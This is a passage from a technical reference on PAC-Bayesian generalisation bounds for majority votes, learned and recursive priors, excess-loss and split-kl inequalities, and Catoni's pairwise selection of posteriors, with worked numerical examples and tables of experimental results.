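The experiments compared a weighted vote of SVMs trained on small subsets of the data with one SVM trained on all the data and tuned by five-fold cross-validation. The last column of the table gives the number of SVMs that together held half the weight when there were as many SVMs as training examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Subset size | Test error of cross-validated SVM | Machines with half the weight |
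|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 2,000 | 112 | 113 | 0 | 2 |
| Skin | 2,000 | 3 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Waveform | 2,000 | 40 | 41 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Adult | 2,000 | 122 | 123 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Ionosphere | 200 | 34 | 35 | 0.06 | 2 |
| AvsB | 1,000 | 16 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Haberman | 150 | 3 | 12 | 0.26 | 26 |
| Breast cancer | 340 | 10 | 11 | 0.05 | 12 |

Thiemann and colleagues plot the vote's error, its running time and the bound against the number of machines. They conclude that relatively few machines match or almost match the cross-validated SVM and that the running time falls dramatically. The cross-validated SVM is slow to train because it tries every combination of seven penalties for training errors and five kernel widths. With five folds, this takes 175 trainings on four fifths of the data and one on all of it. Each small machine uses one of the five widths, chosen at random, and needs no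 tuned penalty because it can separate its few examples perfectly.

By a rough count, one small machine on Waveform needs about 82,000 kernel evaluations, nearly all of them for validation, while the cross-validated SVM needs about 560 million. A hundred machines would need about 1.5% as many evaluations as the cross-validated SVM, but 2,000 machines would need almost 30%.

How tight the bound is depends on the dataset, although it has been described as exceptionally tight. With 2,000 machines on Mushrooms, a random draw with no validation errors has a certificate of at most 0.008. With 200 machines on Ionosphere, each machine has only 165 validation examples, and a validation error of 0.06 can give a certificate as high as 0.19.

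Choosing γ by minimising the bound gave test errors comparable to those from choosing it by validation on 50 to 600 additional examples, which were not needed to minimise the bound. Validation meant trying nine values of γ between 0.05 and 1.9 and keeping the one whose vote had the lowest error on the additional examples.

The weights matter mainly because they identify good machines. The weighted vote was significantly better than a vote with equal weights, but only about as good as the single best machine. On six of the eight datasets, half the weight was on four or fewer machines.

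The 2016 version offers a partial explanation of why small subsets are enough. Suppose that a hyperplane through the origin separates the data perfectly, and that each machine is a hyperplane that fits its own independent subset without error. With d features, the probability that all M machines have a risk above ε is at most

exp( −M( sε/(d − 1) − log(2(d − 1)) ) ).

If s is of order d log d/ε and M is of order n/s, the best machine should be about as accurate as one trained on all the data. But for d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the theorem's bound is below 1 only if s exceeds 520. The breast cancer experiment had ten features and used subsets of 11 examples, so the theorem does not explain its success.

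The experiments have two weaknesses. The first is that the main experiment was not repeated several times, an omission Seldin calls a "sin" in an exercise for students, although some comparisons in the appendix average over five splits. The second is that Thiemann and colleagues computed the five kernel widths from the distances between examples of opposite classes in the whole training sample, so each machine depended slightly on its own validation examples and their labels. The effect is probably small because a single median determines all five widths, but strictly the theorem no longer applies. Computing the widths from separate examples would fix this.

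### From a random draw to a weighted vote

The theorem bounds the Gibbs risk, which is the expected error of a classifier drawn at random from the posterior, but the experiments used the weighted vote. The vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk, so a bound of 0.116 on the Gibbs risk gives a bound of about 0.23 for the vote.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. If machines with slightly more than half the weight err on each of 20% of the examples, and no machine errs on the other examples, the draw has a risk of about 0.10 and the vote a risk of 0.20. At the other extreme, if three equally weighted machines each err on a different third of the examples, the draw has a risk of 1/3 but the vote never errs.

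The 2017 paper plots the bound for the random draw beside the test error of the majority vote, a comparison that Seldin's notes describe as strictly incorrect. In these experiments the vote was only slightly better than the draw, and the difference was not significant. A learner that can accept random predictions could therefore use the draw and keep its smaller bound with little loss of accuracy. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) points out that many learners cannot accept random predictions. It develops a general method for converting PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for a single fixed predictor and applies it to majority votes.

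### Counting joint errors

Bounding the vote's risk by twice the Gibbs risk doesn't account for whether the machines err on the same examples, although voting helps only when they err on different ones. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) uses the tandem loss, the probability that two machines drawn independently according to their weights both err on a random example. Let Z be the total weight of the machines that err on a random example. The tandem loss equals E[Z²], and the vote errs only if Z is at least 1/2, so Markov's inequality applied to Z² bounds the vote's risk by four times the tandem loss.

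Suppose 50 equally weighted machines each have a risk of 0.10. If their errors are independent, the new bound is 0.047 and the old one 0.20. If the machines are identical, the new bound is 0.40, twice the old one. For two classes, the tandem loss is the Gibbs risk minus half the probability that two drawn machines disagree. The new bound is therefore smaller exactly when the probability of disagreement exceeds the Gibbs risk.

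Replacing r(ρ) with the observed tandem loss and doubling the divergence in the PAC-Bayes-λ bound gives a certificate. The learner must measure each pair's tandem loss on examples that neither machine trained on, which favours small subsets. With s = 100, every pair shares at least 9,800 validation examples. If each machine instead trains on a random 8,000 examples, two machines share only about 400 on average. For the 50 independent machines with s = 100, the certificate for the vote is about 0.07, compared with 0.23 from doubling the Gibbs risk. Minimising the first bound can make the vote worse on new data, but minimising the tandem bound typically does not.

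Seldin's notes, in their January 2026 version, add a lower bound to the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. For all ρ and all γ > 0,

R(ρ) ≥ (1 − γ/2) r(ρ) − ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√m/δ) ) / (γm),

and it holds together with the upper bound without splitting δ. Applied to disagreements, which require no labels when there are two classes, it lets the learner use unlabelled data. Seldin expects this to be better than measuring the tandem loss directly only if the number of unlabelled examples is at least the square of the number of labelled ones, or 100 million for a learner with 10,000.

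*Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) refines the tandem bound by subtracting an offset α < 1/2 from Z before squaring. The vote's risk is then at most E[(Z − α)²]/(1/2 − α)², which is the tandem bound when α = 0. For the 50 independent machines, the best α lowers the bound from 0.047 to 0.011, without accounting for sampling error.

The same bounds can be used to weight an ensemble of neural networks, provided each network is fixed before the learner uses its validation examples. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) describes earlier work that optimised the networks and their weights together by minimising a second-order bound. Optimising them together loses the formal guarantee, and in the experiments with larger networks it did not improve on equal weights.

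## Learning the prior on part of the sample

In the support vector machine experiments, the learner trained each machine on one part of the sample and used the rest only for validation. The learner can also use the first part to learn a prior, then continue learning from the rest to obtain the posterior.

The learner splits the sample into S₁ and S₂ and trains a prior π on S₁, for example a Gaussian centred on the weights of a network trained there. It then trains the posterior ρ on all the data and computes a PAC-Bayes bound with π as the prior and only the m examples in S₂ as the sample. The bound is valid because π does not depend on S₂. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, trace the method to a 2007 paper by Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor.

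A learned prior is usually closer to the posterior, which lowers the KL divergence, but m replaces n in the denominator. Take a posterior with an empirical loss of 0.10 and the Seeger-Langford bound with log(2√m/δ), and compare a prior fixed in advance with one learned on half of the 10,000 examples:

- Fixed prior, divergence 500: (500 + 8.3)/10,000 = 0.051, which gives a certificate of 0.221.
- Learned prior, divergence 50: (50 + 7.9)/5,000 = 0.012, which gives a certificate of 0.152.

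Halving the denominator doubles the weight of each unit of divergence, so the learned prior has to cut the divergence by slightly more than half, here to below 246. Ambroladze and colleagues observed that setting S₁ aside to learn the prior does not always improve the bound.

With 50 candidates, the learner can train a separate prior for each one on S₁. Choosing the lowest certificate then adds log 50 to the numerator, as it does for priors from a fixed list, and raises the certificate from 0.152 to 0.154. Trying five split sizes would add log 5. If the posterior equals the learned prior, the divergence is zero and the method reduces to evaluating a finished candidate on held-out data.

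### Total loss and excess loss

Some of the margin would remain even if the divergence were zero. The average loss of one fixed predictor with risk 0.10 varies by about √(0.09/5,000), or 0.004, from one set of 5,000 examples to another. This variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, and no bound can remove it, because the data do not determine the risk any more precisely. When the risk is close to zero, though, the variation can be as small as 1/m.

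The divergence makes the slow term larger. For small B, the Seeger-Langford margin is roughly √(2r(ρ)B), where B is the right-hand side of the bound and contains the divergence.

The difference between two predictors' losses can be much easier to estimate than either loss alone. Let h₁ be a reference predictor trained on S₁, such as the one with the lowest loss there. The excess loss of a predictor on an example is its own loss minus the loss of h₁. For classification error, this is zero unless exactly one of the two errs. If exactly one errs on 2% of examples, the second moment of the excess loss is 0.02, however many mistakes the two have in common. Under the Bernstein condition, the second moment shrinks with the excess risk, which is why excess losses can have fast rates.

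The learner can use this by writing

R(ρ) = [ R(ρ) − R(h₁) ] + R(h₁)

and bounding the two parts separately on S₂, each with failure probability δ/2. The first part needs a PAC-Bayes bound, because ρ depends on S₂. For the second, the held-out bound for a single predictor is enough, with log(2/δ) as its whole numerator. The error of order 1/√m is still there, but the divergence no longer multiplies it. The reference requires no extra data, since the learner has already set S₁ aside for the prior.

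### The un-expected Bernstein bound

Bernstein's inequality contains the expected square of the excess loss, which the learner does not know. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, replaced it with the observed square. Their lemma concerns a random variable X that never exceeds b. For any η between 0 and 1/b,

exp( η( E[X] − X − cX² ) ) has expectation at most 1, where c = ( −log(1 − ηb) − ηb )/(ηb²).

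For small η, c is about η/2. The proof starts from a known inequality, exp(−ηX − ηcX²) ≤ 1 − ηX. Taking expectations turns the right side into 1 − ηE[X], which is at most exp(−ηE[X]), and rearranging gives the lemma. The name refers to the square, which has moved outside the expectation. With the excess loss as X, the usual PAC-Bayes steps then bound the excess risk of ρ by

observed excess loss + cV + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) )/(ηm),

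where V is the average squared excess loss on the sample. A union bound over the grid 1/(2b), 1/(4b), … lets the learner choose η afterwards.

Mhammedi and colleagues also gave each half of the sample both roles. They train one posterior ρ on all n examples, a prior π₁ and reference h₁ on the first half, and a prior π₂ and reference h₂ on the second. The "forward" part of the bound evaluates ρ on the second half with π₁ and h₁, and the "backward" part evaluates it on the first half with π₂ and h₂. If the grid has L values, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

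R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [ cV + ( KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂) + 2 log(L/δ) )/(ηn) ] + [ c′V′ + log(L/δ)/(νn) ].

Here V compares the losses of ρ with those of the two references, V′ is the average squared loss of the references, and c′ is the value of c at a second grid point ν. With good choices of η and ν, the first bracket, which is the only one containing the divergences, is of order √(V × divergences/n) and the second is of order √(V′/n), plus terms of order 1/n and logarithms. Under the Bernstein condition with exponent β, the first bracket is at most of order (D/n)^(1/(2−β)) plus the excess risks of the posterior and the references, where D is the sum of the divergences and the logarithmic term.

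Going forward and backward uses every example for evaluation, and the result no longer depends on which half the learner trained the prior on. This procedure does not restore the full sample size in the divergence term, because dividing the sum of two divergences by n is the same as dividing their average by n/2.

The size of V depends on how stable the training procedure is. If a classifier trained on half the data errs on nearly the same examples as one trained on all of it, V is close to zero even when both err often. In experiments with logistic regression on eight datasets, the new bound was lower than the Seeger-Langford bound on the six largest. It was 0.195 compared with 0.234 on Adult (24,130 training examples), and 0.018 compared with 0.055 on Mushroom (6,500). On Haberman, the smallest dataset (244), the new bound was higher, at 0.521 compared with 0.411. Mhammedi and colleagues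 suggest that their regularisation was too weak there to keep the half-sample classifiers close to the full-sample one.

This comparison changes both the bound and the prior, since the Seeger-Langford bound used a prior fixed in advance. Mhammedi and colleagues note that learned priors substantially improve the older bounds too.

### Splitting the excess loss

Wu and Seldin (2022) used learned priors for all the bounds in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*. They also derived a new bound for excess classification losses, which take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

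The Seeger-Langford bound is very tight for losses of 0 and 1. An excess loss lies between −1 and 1, so the learner has to rescale it to between 0 and 1 before applying the bound. Most examples then have a loss of exactly ½, but this doesn't tighten the bound. The split-kl inequality avoids rescaling by writing the excess loss as Z⁺ − Z⁻, where Z⁺ is 1 if only the new predictor errs and Z⁻ is 1 if only the reference errs. Both are binary, so the learner takes an upper kl bound on the mean of Z⁺ and subtracts a lower kl bound on the mean of Z⁻. In the PAC-Bayes version, the numerator in each kl bound is KL(ρ‖π) + log(4√m/δ).

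Suppose that on the 5,000 examples in S₂, a predictor drawn from the posterior is wrong and the reference right 1% of the time, and the reverse happens another 1% of the time, so the observed excess loss is zero. With a divergence of 50 and half of δ, the rescaled Seeger-Langford bound on the excess risk is 0.152, the split-kl bound is 0.032 and the un-expected Bernstein bound is 0.030.

To bound the total loss, we add the bound on the reference's risk, which is 0.112 if the reference's held-out loss is 0.10. The table compares this sum with a direct bound on the total loss.

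| Divergence from the learned prior | Direct bound | Split-kl bound plus reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| 200 | 0.208 | 0.181 |

The decomposition helps when the divergence is large. At a divergence of 5 it makes the bound slightly worse, because requiring several guarantees loosens the bound and there is little divergence left to reduce. This fits what Wu and Seldin found when they repeated the experiment of Mhammedi and colleagues with learned priors throughout. The Seeger-Langford, un-expected Bernstein and split-kl bounds were about equal, which they attribute to the learned priors having already made the divergence small. Most of the benefit in this experiment thus seems to come from the priors.

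(Wu and Seldin's theorem for two halves contains the divergence from an equal mixture of π₁ and π₂. It should be the average of the two divergences, as in their text. A predictor that memorised the first half can be close to the mixture and still err often on new data.)

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

In all these bounds, the data that trained the prior say nothing about how good it is. A prior trained on ten examples gets the same treatment as one trained on 5,000, and only the last part of the sample counts in the denominator. Training priors in several stages therefore brings no benefit from the earlier evaluations. Wu and colleagues solved this with a different reference. Let π₀ be a prior fixed in advance and π_1, …, π_T a sequence of posteriors, each the prior for the next. Then

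R(π_t) = [ R(π_t) − γ_t R(π_{t−1}) ] + γ_t R(π_{t−1}),

where γ_t is a coefficient, normally below 1. The last term is again the Gibbs risk of a posterior, so the learner can bound it in the same way, back to stage one. The procedure is as follows.

1. Split the sample into T parts, S_1 to S_T.
2. At stage t, train π_t on S_1, …, S_t, with π_{t−1} as the prior.
3. Evaluate π_t on S_t, …, S_T, which are all the examples that π_{t−1} has not used.
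4. For the first stage, let B_1 be the Seeger-Langford bound on all n examples. For each later stage, compute a bound E_t on the excess in square brackets and set B_t = E_t + γ_t B_{t−1}.

The part S_t can serve for both training and evaluation because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once. However, π_t can't be trained on the later parts, since it has to be a valid prior for them.

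Each of the T bounds is allowed to fail with probability δ/T, which adds log T to its numerator. For eight stages this is 2.1, which is negligible with tens of thousands of examples. Since all T bounds hold simultaneously, the learner can stop at whichever stage has the lowest bound without further correction.

A small γ_t reduces the looseness inherited from earlier stages but leaves more of the loss in the excess term. The learner must either choose γ_t using only S_1 to S_{t−1} or take a union bound over a grid of values, which loosens the result. Because the reference's loss is multiplied by γ_t, the excess loss has four possible values, −γ_t, 0, 1 − γ_t and 1. Wu and colleagues therefore extend the split-kl inequality. They write the excess loss as −γ_t plus a weighted sum of three binary variables, which indicate whether it is at least 0, at least 1 − γ_t, and equal to 1, and they bound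 the mean of each variable. Because the reference is random, they draw a fresh predictor from π_{t−1} for every evaluation example.

The experiments tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing items), each with 60,000 training images. The predictors were neural networks with Gaussian distributions over their weights, and γ was ½ at every stage. The single-split methods used 30,000 images for the prior. The numbers are averages over five runs.

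| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion test error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Single split | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Single split with excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 6 stages | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
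| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two stages, the recursive bound is looser than the one from a single split with excess loss. It includes half of B_1, which contains the divergence from an uninformed prior, whereas the bound on a single reference predictor has no divergence term. Adding stages solves this problem by reducing the share of B_1. The eight-stage version starts with 469 images and roughly doubles the training set at each stage from the second on. On MNIST, its first posterior misclassifies 53% of the test digits and has a bound of 0.612, but only 1/128 of that bound enters the final one. The divergence between successive posteriors falls from about 1,800 at stage two to 18 at stage eight.

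By then the bound has nearly stopped improving. The last stage lowers it on MNIST from 0.166 to 0.158. That stage's excess term is 0.074, and if further stages had the same excess term, the bound would approach twice that, 0.148.

These are good results for PAC-Bayes bounds, but a plain held-out bound would be tighter. The seventh posterior has a test error of 0.099 and was trained without the last 30,000 images. If its error on those images is also 0.099, the held-out bound certifies a risk below about 0.103. Training on the last part lowers the test error by only 0.002, and the resulting bound is 0.055 higher. The recursive bound is therefore worth using only if the final stage improves the predictor substantially, or if the learner cannot leave a large part of the sample out of training.

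### Cross-bounding two halves

Recent work on majority votes trains the voters, as well as the priors, on the two halves of the sample. In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, Leblanc and Germain (2025) build a random forest of 200 decision trees, 100 on S₁ and 100 on S₂, and evaluate each group on the half it was not trained on. They take the bound from Zantedeschi et al. (2021), who called it a cross-bounding certificate.

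Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, prove a version for fixed votes. The learner uses S₂ to train a first set of voters and a prior P₁ over ways of weighting them. On S₁ it learns a posterior Q₁ over these weightings and draws one, w₁, which defines a single majority vote. It does the same with the halves exchanged to get a second vote. The proof has three steps:

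1. The first set of voters and P₁ do not depend on S₁. A single-draw form of the Seeger-Langford bound therefore holds for the first vote on the n₁ examples in S₁, with failure probability δ/2. Its right-hand side is A₁ = ( log(Q₁(w₁)/P₁(w₁)) + log(4√n₁/δ) )/n₁.
2. The same argument gives a bound A₂ for the second vote on S₂.
3. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The binary divergence kl is jointly convex, so for any fixed τ between 0 and 1,

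   kl( τr₁ + (1−τ)r₂ ‖ τR₁ + (1−τ)R₂ ) ≤ τA₁ + (1−τ)A₂,

   where r₁ and r₂ are the votes' empirical risks and R₁ and R₂ their true risks.

The result certifies the weighted average of two risks, so it applies directly to a learner that picks one of the two votes at random for each prediction. If the learner instead merges them into one vote with equal weights, the merged vote can err only when at least one of the two does. Its risk is at most R₁ + R₂, which is twice the certified average at τ = ½. The learner can also deploy just one vote, since the first two steps give each its own certificate without reducing δ further.

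Cross-bounding uses all the data but does not tighten the bound. If each vote has an empirical risk of 0.10 on 5,000 examples and a log ratio of 50, the certificate for the average is 0.152, the same as for the single split at the start of this section.

In experiments by Bastian and colleagues, certificates for one drawn vote were much tighter than those obtained by doubling the Gibbs risk, but usually slightly looser than those for a vote redrawn at every prediction.

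As with the language-model judges, choosing by the lowest bound can favour a worse predictor. For each dataset, Leblanc and Germain tried several kinds of distribution over the weights and reported the one with the lowest bound. On MNIST, this selected a distribution that draws one tree at a time, whose vote had a bound of 0.236 and a test error of 0.226. A Dirichlet distribution, which draws a whole set of weights, gave a vote with a higher bound of 0.313 but a test error of 0.043.

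Their method for turning a Gibbs bound into a bound for the vote helps explain this. For the one-tree distribution, it divides the Gibbs bound by the smallest total weight, among all groups of trees, that is at least ½. With many equal weights, this divisor is about ½, which gives the usual factor of 2. If one tree has nearly all the weight, the divisor is close to 1 and the bound hardly grows. After training, Leblanc and Germain set small weights to zero and increase the largest ones for as long as the bound improves. This lowers the certificate, but it also removes much of the averaging that makes a forest more accurate than a tree.

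## Comparing candidate posteriors in pairs

A learner can also train every candidate on all 10,000 examples and use the same examples to compare the candidates two at a time. Catoni proposed such a selection scheme for classification, building on relative bounds that Audibert had studied in a 2004 dissertation. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Alquier, 2007) extended it to regression, density estimation and other losses.

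### Bounding a difference

Take two posteriors ρ_1 and ρ_2 with priors π_1 and π_2, and draw one predictor from each. Let V be the share of the n training examples on which exactly one of the two errs, averaged over independent draws. For classification error and any η > 0 fixed in advance, Catoni's bound implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ_1 and ρ_2 at once,

R(ρ_2) − R(ρ_1) ≤ (η/tanh η) × [ r(ρ_2) − r(ρ_1) + ηV/2 + ( KL(ρ_1‖π_1) + KL(ρ_2‖π_2) + log(1/δ) )/(ηn) ].

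The factor in front is 1.003 at η = 0.1 and 1.08 at η = 0.5.

For the proof, let X be the difference between two fixed predictors' losses on one example, and let t = tanh η. The examples are independent, so the product over the sample of (1 − tX)/(1 − tE[X]) has expectation 1. Since X is −1, 0 or 1, log(1 − tX) equals −ηX − X² log cosh η exactly. Summing over the sample therefore gives the observed difference in loss and the observed V, so no unknown variance appears. The rest of the proof follows Catoni's basic bound, with a prior over pairs of predictors. The divergence of an independent pair from its prior is the sum of the two separate divergences, so the bound includes a divergence term for each posterior.

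Suppose ρ_1 has a training loss of 0.12 and ρ_2 one of 0.10, each with a divergence of 20. Both err on 9.5% of the examples, only ρ_1 errs on 2.5%, and only ρ_2 errs on 0.5%. Separate Seeger-Langford bounds put R(ρ_2) below 0.124 and R(ρ_1) above 0.097, so ρ_2 could still be worse by almost 0.028. The bound on the difference, with a well-chosen η, shows that ρ_2 is better by at least 0.004. Shared errors cancel in the difference, as with the excess losses in the previous section, leaving only the 3% of examples on which exactly one posterior errs.

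For other bounded losses, the argument is the same but the logarithm is no longer exactly quadratic. (Alquier's corollary keeps ηV/2, with V the mean squared difference in loss, which is slightly too small. The un-expected Bernstein bound in the previous section has the correct constant, at most 0.77η in the range that Alquier allows. This does not affect the rates.)

Unbounded losses need an extra assumption. Alquier considers a loss equal to cn with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. Its risk is c, but about 37% of samples of size n contain only zeros, so no bound computed from the data can work in general. Alquier therefore bounds the risk difference after cutting off large differences in loss at a level τ. If the average of exp(b|loss|) is at most B for every predictor, the cut-off changes the risk difference by at most (2B/b) exp(−bτ/2).

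### The selection rule

Let B(i,j) be the upper bound on R(ρ_i) − R(ρ_j), with δ split so that the bounds hold for all pairs and for a grid of η values. This notation follows Alquier's order of arguments, which Catoni reverses. When the bounds hold, ρ_i is at least as good as ρ_j if B(i,j) is zero or negative. The learner then proceeds as follows.

1. Number the posteriors in order of complexity, with ρ_1 the simplest.
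2. For each pair, compute the chained bound B̃(i,j), the smallest total of the pairwise bounds along any path from i to j.
3. For each k, let s(k) be the smallest j for which B̃(k,j) > 0. This is the first posterior that the data do not prove to be as bad as ρ_k or worse.
4. Choose the k with the largest s(k). If several tie, take the smallest k among them.

The rule is thus designed to select a posterior that provably does at least as well as the longest possible run of simple ones. Chaining does not reduce the confidence level, because all the pairwise bounds hold simultaneously and so do their sums. The direct comparison is one of the paths, so the chained bound is never larger than the direct one.

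### Three posteriors

Suppose three posteriors ρ_1, ρ_2 and ρ_3 have training losses of 0.150, 0.125 and 0.101, and divergences of 3, 4 and 68 from their priors. V is 0.15 for ρ_1 and ρ_2, 0.03 for ρ_2 and ρ_3, and 0.18 for ρ_1 and ρ_3. The grid for η has the 14 values 1/n, 2/n, 4/n and so on. With equal weights on the grid values and on the three priors, and 95% confidence, the logarithms add 7.8 to each numerator. The table shows the direct bounds B(i,j).

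| | Minus R(ρ_1) | Minus R(ρ_2) | Minus R(ρ_3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(ρ_1) | | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| R(ρ_2) | −0.003 | | 0.052 |
| R(ρ_3) | 0.006 | −0.004 | |

The pairwise bounds show that ρ_2 is better than ρ_1 and that ρ_3 is better than ρ_2, but the direct comparison of ρ_3 with ρ_1 is inconclusive because both V and the divergence are high. In each step through ρ_2, only one of them is high. Adding the bounds for the two steps gives a bound of −0.004 − 0.003 = −0.007 for ρ_3 against ρ_1.

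The data do not prove that ρ_1 is as good as ρ_2, so s(1) = 2. They prove that ρ_2 is better than ρ_1 but do not prove that it is as good as ρ_3, so s(2) = 3. They prove that ρ_3 is better than both of the others, so no j qualifies for s(3), and we can set it to 4. The rule therefore chooses ρ_3. Without chaining, s(3) would be 1 and the rule would choose ρ_2, although the data prove that ρ_3 is better than ρ_2.

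This calculation uses Catoni's convention that B̃(k,k) = 0, so comparing a posterior with itself never stops its count. Alquier does not state this convention. Without it, the formula makes B̃(k,k) positive and the three counts are 1, 2 and 3, but the choice is still ρ_3.

The convention can matter, however. Suppose we can prove from the data only that ρ_3 is better than ρ_1. With the convention, the counts are 2, 1 and 2, and the tie goes to ρ_1, even though ρ_3 is provably better. Without it, the counts are 1, 1 and 2, and the rule chooses ρ_3. Catoni describes a separate improvement step that would correct the choice of ρ_1. The learner moves from the current posterior to the one with the lowest chained bound relative to it, if that bound is negative. One step is enough because chained bounds add up along paths, so no further step can have a negative bound.

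### The guarantee

Let k̂ be the chosen index and ŝ = s(k̂). With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bounds hold for every j.

| Position of ρ_j | Upper bound on R(ρ_k̂) − R(ρ_j) |
|---|---|
| j < ŝ | 0 |
| ŝ ≤ j < k̂ | B̃(s(j), j) |
| s(j) = ŝ | B̃(k̂, ŝ) + B̃(ŝ, j) |
| Any other j | B̃(k̂, j) |

The learner can compute all of these. They are small when the posteriors involved are simple and err on similar examples, whatever their training losses. To see why, ignore the factor near 1 and write B(i,j) as r(ρ_i) − r(ρ_j) + S, where the margin S is the same in both directions. If B(i,j) is positive, then r(ρ_j) − r(ρ_i) is less than S, so B(j,i) is less than 2S. Hence, if we cannot prove from the data that ρ_i is better than ρ_j, then ρ_j is worse than ρ_i by at most twice the margin. Every posterior that enters such a margin in the table is no more complex than ρ_j, so a simple competitor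 is never compared through a complicated one.

The guarantee holds for any measure of complexity, but it does not certify the risk of the chosen posterior. The learner still needs an ordinary certificate to report an upper bound on that risk.

### Rates under the margin condition

To get the best rates, Catoni and Alquier measure each divergence from a localised prior and bound it using quantities computed from the data. The candidates are Gibbs posteriors, one for each model and each value of λ in a grid. Let θ_i⋆ be the best predictor in model i, and x_i its excess risk over the best predictor across all the models. Let d_i be the model's dimension in Catoni's sense, p(i) its weight, and D_i = d_i + log( (1 + log₂ n)/(δp(i)) ).

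Alquier assumes bounded losses and the Bernstein condition with exponent 1/κ. The theorem then bounds the risk of a predictor drawn from the chosen posterior, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, by the smallest value over i of

R(θ_i⋆) + C′ max{ √( x_i^(1/κ) D_i/n ), (D_i/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)) },

where C′ depends only on κ, the constant in the condition and the range of the loss.

The inequality is sharp, and the learner does not need to know κ or the dimensions. If model i contains the best predictor, x_i is zero and the error is of order D_i/n for κ = 1, rising towards order √(D_i/n) as κ grows. These powers of n are the best possible. If model i does not contain the best predictor, the bound has a square-root term, as in Lecué's sharp inequality, but with D_i in place of log M. The grid of temperatures adds only about log log n to D_i.

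Alquier also lets the learner restrict each Gibbs posterior to the predictors with the lowest training losses that together hold a fraction q of its weight. The restriction adds log(1/q) to D_i (2.3 for q = 0.1), and the drawn predictor is then close to the one with the lowest training loss.

Catoni's version for classification has large explicit constants. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, its error term exceeds 1 for every model. Even under the most favourable noise condition, a single model of dimension 10 needs almost 28,000 examples before the term falls below 1. Catoni did not try to optimise the constants, and the pairwise bounds on a given sample can be much tighter. The theorem supports the scheme's rate of convergence but gives no useful numerical bound for the running example.

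### The effective temperature

Catoni has a simpler method for choosing the temperature within one model, which compares each posterior with a common scale instead of with the other posteriors. The scale comes from the Gibbs distributions with weights proportional to π(θ) exp(−bR(θ)), where R is the true risk and b ≥ 0. Their average risk falls as b grows, so for a given posterior ρ, some value of b gives a distribution with the same risk as ρ. Catoni calls 1/b the effective temperature of ρ. (Elsewhere in this reference, temperature includes a factor of n.) A lower effective temperature means a lower risk.

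In a model of dimension d, the excess risk of the Gibbs distribution is about d/b. If d is 20 and ρ has an excess risk of 0.01, the Gibbs distribution has the same excess risk when b is about 2,000. The learner knows neither d nor the excess risk, and it cannot compute the Gibbs distribution. But it can use a relative bound to find the largest b for which it can show from the data that ρ is at least as good as that distribution, and choose the posterior with the largest such b. As in the pairwise scheme, the errors that ρ shares with the distribution cancel, so the learner can rank posteriors more precisely than it can estimate their risks.

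Under the margin condition, this method achieves the same rate in n as the pairwise scheme, up to factors of log log n, and needs one calculation per posterior instead of one per pair. Catoni's theorem for this method requires a somewhat stronger assumption about the model's dimension and does not specify the constants.

Effective temperature is too coarse a scale for choosing between models, especially nested ones, because the Gibbs distribution over a union of models does not approach the lowest risk at the required rate as b grows. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* therefore recommends comparing two posteriors directly when they are supported by different models. Catoni suggests starting from the posterior with the lowest effective temperature and then applying the improvement step.

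### Prices and computation

In the localised version for classification, the numerator of a pairwise bound contains a complexity for each of the two posteriors. Fix one free constant of the scheme at 2, as Catoni does when deriving the rates. The complexity of a Gibbs posterior G with inverse temperature λ is then

2 log( G-average of exp(aD(θ)) ) + 3 log( 1/(weight of its model × weight of λ) ) + (3/2) log(3/δ).

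Here D(θ) is the share of training examples on which either θ or a second predictor drawn from G errs, but not both, averaged over the second draw. The quantity a is (n/2) log cosh(2λ/n), which is about λ²/n when λ/n is small. A posterior is therefore simple if its predictors err on the same examples.

The weight terms in the numerator are multiplied by 3. With 50 equally weighted combinations of model and temperature, they add 11.7 for each posterior, or 23.5 for a pair. The grid for η adds 7.9 and the confidence level adds 12.3, so the numerator is 43.7 before including the two averages over G.

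Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, but comparing them takes little computation. Suppose the learner has 100 draws from each posterior and records the share that err on each training example. If these shares are e_i and e_j for a pair of posteriors, then V is the average of e_i(1 − e_j) + e_j(1 − e_i) over the examples. Finding the chained bounds is a shortest-path problem, which a standard algorithm solves in about 50³ = 125,000 steps. Some bounds are negative, but no closed path can have a negative total while the guarantee holds, because the risk differences around it add up to zero. A negative total would show that the sample is one of the rare ones on which the bounds fail.

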